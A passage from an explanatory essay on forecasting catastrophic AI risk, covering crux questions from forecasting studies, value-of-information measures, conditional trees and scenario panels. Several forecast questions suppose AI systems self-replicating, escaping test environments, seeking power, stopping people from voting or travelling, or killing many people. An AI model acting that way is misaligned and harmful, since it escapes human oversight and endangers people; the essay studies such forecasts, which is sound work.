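| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| International agreements pause AI research for six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
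| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

The figures in a row can come from different people, so they need not be consistent. In the first row, for example, the concerned group's risk is 25% after a "yes" and 22.8% after a "no", but its median overall risk was also 25%, and no single forecaster could consistently hold all three views.

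The last row shows that an impressive achievement can matter little to these forecasts. The list consisted of the Collatz conjecture and the Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems still unsolved at the time of the study. The sceptics gave such an event a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but neither group's medians suggest that it would change the risk much.

These conditional forecasts describe what people would infer from an event, which can differ from what the event would cause. For instance, new AI regulation might reduce risk, but its passage could also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough to regulate. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took such signals into account. The forecasts are therefore suitable for an arrow that represents information, as in the MTAIR map, but not for estimating the effect of a policy.

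Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system resisting a powerful government's attempts to shut it down, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that barely meets the criteria.

Two pairs of questions suggest that the answers contain a lot of noise. The concerned group's median risk if AI caused two escalating disasters was 37% in ten-minute forecasts but 17% in longer forecasts on the same question. The sceptics' median chance that at least four of twelve proposed US policies would be in place was 15%, but in a longer forecast they gave 50% to at least five. The chance of at least five should be no higher than the chance of at least four, and slight differences in wording and deadline are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

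### Value of information

A crux can matter little because it is unlikely or because neither answer would change the forecast much. The value of information (VOI) combines the two. It is the expected change in a forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q:

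D(p, q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory. Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms. They prefer this scale because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

One concerned participant, whom they call Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%. Yael gave the crux about self-replicating AI a 31.5% chance. The risk would be 30.5% after a "yes" and 19.4% after a "no", so the value of the crux to Yael was:

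0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.0032

This number is easier to interpret as a share of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Yael's maximum is 0.234, so the crux provides about 1.35% of it. Blake, a sceptic, gave the same crux a 15% chance and would raise their forecast only from 0.20% to 0.22% after a "yes", so the crux provides about 0.01% of Blake's maximum.

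The median value of each person's best crux was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics, but the best crux varied from person to person. When the researchers ranked the 2030 cruxes by median value, each group's top question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds (superforecasters for the sceptics, alignment researchers for the concerned group).

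Such a question is informative partly because its answer sums up other evidence. If several alignment researchers halve their estimates, they have probably seen better safety methods, slower progress or stronger regulation. The answer is a common effect of many cruxes, so the question's value overlaps with theirs. The question also gives little guidance on what to investigate.

An event can also be alarming but have little expected value as a crux because it is unlikely. The median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused the two escalating disasters, but the sceptics gave that only a 0.25% chance in the longer forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". A policymaker who wants warning signs may care more about them than about the cruxes with the highest expected value.

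### How far a crux would narrow a disagreement

A second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is the expected fall in disagreement between two people. The gap between their probabilities a and b is D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to:

gap = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

The value of discrimination is the gap now minus the average gap after the crux resolves:

VOD = gap now − [w × gap if C + (1 − w) × gap if not C]

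Here w is a compromise probability for the crux, calculated from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The measure is positive if resolving the crux would, on average, bring them closer together and negative if it would drive them apart.

Blake and Yael were the median pair among the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, ranked by the share of each pair's disagreement that resolving the self-replication crux would remove.

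| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Gap on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% combine to 22.2%. The average gap afterwards is therefore 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466, about 5% smaller than now.

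This is the source of the study's best-known result, that one of its top cruxes would close about 1 of the roughly 20 percentage points between the groups. The report gives the reduction for Blake and Yael as 1.22 points, which it gets by applying the 5.35% reduction on the log scale to the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the gaps in percentage points gives a reduction of 1.04. With either figure, the crux would leave nearly all of the disagreement in place.

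A "yes" would widen the gap between Yael and Blake because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. They would converge after a "no" because Yael's level of worry would fall toward Blake's.

How much the forecasts should converge also depends on how Yael and Blake disagree about the crux's probability. If Yael's 31.5% is right, their average forecasts after the answer remain 22.9% for Yael and about 0.2% for Blake, so the average gap stays at 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is right, the average gap falls by 1.8 points. On average, the answer should narrow the gap only to the extent that Yael overestimates the crux's probability.

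The same reasoning explains why the question about alignment researchers would increase the groups' disagreement, by about 10% for the median pair. The concerned group's median probability for this reassuring event was 20% and the sceptics' was 3%, which combine to about 8%. If 8% is right, the event is less likely than the concerned group expects, so that group's average forecast will rise while the sceptics' stays the same.

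The self-replication crux has a deadline of 31 December 2030. It resolves "yes" if METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project concludes that leading models have all three abilities, under real-world conditions or a close simulation. A single AI system escaping from a test environment would not be enough. The question could resolve "yes" at any time but cannot resolve "no" before the deadline, so the convergence the study expects cannot happen in 2026.

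Much of the remaining disagreement concerns what happens after 2030. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. The groups are much closer on whether AI will eventually do great harm than on whether it will do so this century. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

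The two groups' estimates changed little over eight weeks of discussion. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI in those months. The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

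### Why the scores cannot be added

Ten cruxes that each close 5% of a disagreement on their own would together close half of it only if they provided separate information.

The self-replication crux is a clear example of overlap, because participants in the study forecast it twice, once quickly and once at length. For the median concerned participant, the quick version provided 1.74% of the maximum value and the long version 1.35%. These add up to 3.09%, but anyone who knew the answer to one would learn almost nothing from the other.

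Two cruxes can also be more informative together than separately. Suppose two rival countries each have a 50% chance of building a very powerful AI system, independently of each other. A forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 19% if exactly one succeeds, because that country might attack or its rival might panic, and 1% if both succeed or both fail. The overall risk is therefore 10%. Learning whether one country succeeds leaves the forecast at 10%, but learning both outcomes moves it to 19% or 1%.

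Learning that the first country has succeeded leaves the risk at 10%, because the second is still equally likely to succeed or fail. Each crux alone therefore has no value. Knowing both outcomes shows whether the risk is 19% or 1%, and has about 17% of the maximum value.

The correct rule resembles the chain rule for probabilities:

value of A and B = value of A + value of B once the answer to A is known

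The last term is zero for two versions of the same question. In the example of the two countries, it makes up the whole value. Calculating it requires forecasts for combinations of answers, which Rosenberg and colleagues did not collect.

Each row of the Forecasting Research Institute's published *adversarial-collab* data contains one person's probability of catastrophe, their probability that one crux resolves "yes", and their probability of catastrophe if it does. In one row, a sceptic called Eve gives catastrophe a 3% probability with or without a wave of AI cyberattacks, so the crux scores zero. Because each row covers only one crux, the data don't show whether the attacks would change her estimate if, say, AI could also copy itself. Some participants also changed their overall estimate between cruxes, so one person's scores may not be based on the same starting estimate.

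In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute lists the correlations between cruxes as an open question. It expects, for example, that AI is more likely to write and deploy other AI on its own in worlds where METR finds power-seeking AI.

### Questions from conditional trees

FRI collected forecasts on combinations of events in its study of conditional trees. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each event branches into "yes" and "no", and each later probability is conditional on the earlier answers on that branch.

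McCaslin and colleagues began by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The final question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a population below 5,000. An interview usually followed these steps:

1. The interviewee estimated the probability of extinction.
2. They suggested events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise their estimate a lot.
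3. They chose the best event, made it more specific and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened.
4. They assumed it had happened and repeated the process for a later date, and usually for a third.

The researchers turned the results into 75 questions with detailed criteria. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, spent about a minute scoring each one. The researchers used these scores, along with rankings from colleagues standing in for concerned experts, to choose a smaller set. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question in that set.

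For comparison, the superforecasters judged some of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions about later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The result is encouraging for the method, although "nine times" is relative to a very low base. The interview questions about 2030 averaged only 1.2% of the maximum value. Popular questions are also easy to outperform, since people often choose them for their intrinsic interest.

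Some of the ninefold advantage may also come from screening out weak questions. One question from the bottom half of the early rankings, about AI buying goods on its own, stayed in the set as a check. For the superforecasters, it provided only 0.02% of the maximum, less than most of the popular questions did.

One person had a large effect on the averages. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would prevent many people from voting, travelling or using their money. It provided 3.6% of the maximum on average, but 25% for one superforecaster. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of their total risk came from worlds in which it did. Without that answer, the average would be about 0.5%.

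Some interview questions combined two conditions. One was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. On average, the superforecasters said a "yes" would multiply their estimates by 23. The second condition matters because a disaster followed by a strong response might be reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues think most of the highest-value questions probably combine conditions, but they found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events. Each extra condition makes a "yes" less likely, so adding more will eventually reduce the question's value.

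A question can also leave out an important condition. One question was whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070. The experts said a "yes" would raise the risk by half on average, while the superforecasters said it would lower the risk by a fifth. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all. A tree could separate having no AGI from having unaligned AGI by first branching on whether AGI exists.

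### Why the branches multiply

The numbers along a branch multiply for two reasons. The probability of reaching the end of the branch follows from the chain rule. The risk at the end is the original risk multiplied by the change at each step:

P(U given A and B) = P(U) × [P(U given A) / P(U)] × [P(U given A and B) / P(U given A)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so this equation is always true. It does not assume that A and B are independent, but the second multiplier has to be the effect of B in a world where A has already happened.

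In an invented example, a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance. Event A, the arrival of cheap, deadly pathogens, has a 30% chance and would raise that risk to 2%. Event B, a mass-casualty AI accident, has a 10% chance if A happens and a 2% chance if it does not. The risk of extinction is 8% if both happen and 5% if only B happens.

| | Correct branch | Separate figures for A and B |
|---|---|---|
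| Chance that both happen | 30% × 10% = 3% | 30% × 4.4% = 1.3% |
| Increase in risk if both happen | 2 × 4 = 8 times | 2 × 7 = 14 times |

Multiplying the separate figures makes the combination of A and B look less likely and more dangerous than it is. B alone multiplies the risk by seven partly because B is evidence for A, so also multiplying by A's effect counts A twice.

The shortcut can produce impossible probabilities, as the superforecasters' answers show. McCaslin and colleagues chose four of the most informative questions, on AI preventing people from voting or travelling, a million deaths, extinction-level pathogens and power-seeking AI. Taken separately, a "yes" to each would multiply the risk by an average of 13.4, 23.2, 1.9 and 2.4 respectively. Multiplying these factors together would raise the group's average risk of 0.25% by about 1,400 times, to about 350%.

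Seven of the superforecasters then gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no". They put the risk at 10.7 times their current estimate if all four events happened and 0.3 times if none did. Part of the gap between 10.7 and 1,400 comes from averaging, because a few people with very large multipliers dominated the figures for the separate events. But however the forecasts are averaged, it isn't valid to multiply the separate effects without checking how they overlap.

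The simplified tree, shown below the full one, uses only the pathogen question and the question about a million deaths. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would resolve "yes", in which case the risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%. That branch accounts for about 19% of the total risk (0.0282 × 0.0621 / 0.0094).

The starting risk was 0.94% rather than 0.25%, mainly because two participants had raised their estimates about fourfold since the earlier survey. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have caused these increases. If thinking through the scenarios did, then asking people about combinations changes their beliefs as well as recording them.

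The researchers made sure that each person's 16 probabilities added up to 100%, and showed participants the overall risk that their answers implied. But they averaged the probabilities of the combinations separately from the risks within them. As with the networks of several experts, this loses the links between each person's answers.

Trees also grow quickly as questions are added. Four questions need 15 probabilities for the combinations and 16 estimates of risk. The study therefore tested only one set of four, with seven people who mostly considered extinction very unlikely. The experts forecast the questions separately, so there is no comparable tree for people who think the risk is high.

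### Bundling developments into scenarios

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, groups the many possible combinations of outcomes into scenarios. One of its questions describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Each covers abilities in research, software, writing, household robots and other areas.

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. The panel's average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving about half for moderate.

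Scenarios group developments that are thought to share a cause, the general pace of AI progress. Suppose the rapid scenario has four features, each with an 80% chance in a fast world and a 10% chance otherwise, and the world has a 30% chance of being fast. All four then happen together 12% of the time. Treating them as independent would give 0.9%.

But the panel was asked which scenario matches reality best, and a scenario can be the best match without being right in every detail. In the same example, at least three of the four features occur 25% of the time, twice as often as all four. The 23% for rapid progress is therefore the chance that this scenario is the best match, not the chance that AI will do everything it describes.

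Critics objected that respondents had to choose among the three scenarios even if they expected less progress than the slow one, and that calling an already ambitious future "slow" might lead people to expect more progress. One of the panel report's authors replied that "best matching" allows the slow scenario to include anything slower, and the rapid one anything faster. The author added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that the survey had other questions for extreme outcomes.

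The reply answers the complaint that pessimists about progress had no option to choose, but it doesn't rule out that the wording affected people's answers. It also means that the slow category includes both a future in which AI stops improving in 2026 and one in which it narrowly misses the moderate scenario, though the two could have very different implications for risk.

In response to a second criticism, FRI now reports the results as predicted shares of the panel instead of probabilities of the scenarios. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which can differ from the scenario's probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that half the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will choose it and a 50% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average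 share of 50%, but only the second thinks there is a 50% chance of clearly rapid progress.

The scenarios would be more informative about existential risk if panellists also estimated the chance of catastrophe in each one. Averaging those estimates, weighted by the probability of each scenario, would give an overall risk that accounts for the factors' shared dependence on the pace of progress. Predicted vote shares cannot serve as the weights because they are not probabilities of the scenarios.

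### Learning from short-term accuracy

Some of the tournament's early questions now have answers. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters and experts had greatly underestimated near-term AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

Whether this should change anyone's estimate of extinction depends on the reasons for that estimate. The median sceptic's date of 2450 suggests that slow progress was an important part of the sceptical case, and faster progress weakens that part. One sceptic, for example, said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. But many sceptics also argued that killing every human would be very difficult, and a benchmark result provides little evidence about that.

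Accuracy could also affect which forecasters people trust. Suppose a reader equally trusts a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and a concerned forecaster who puts it at 20%. Then an AI result occurs that the sceptic had given a 10% chance and the concerned forecaster a 30% chance. If the reader treats the two forecasters as rival models of the future, the reader's trust in the concerned forecaster should rise from 50% to 75%, and the reader's estimate of the risk from 10% to 15%. This assumes that someone who is right about AI progress is more likely to be right about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much people should rely on that assumption, even after most of its 2030 questions resolve.

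A long list of correct predictions may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Ten results that each favoured the concerned forecaster by three to one would together favour that forecaster by about 59,000 to one if they were independent, but by only three to one if they all reflected the same unexpectedly fast progress.
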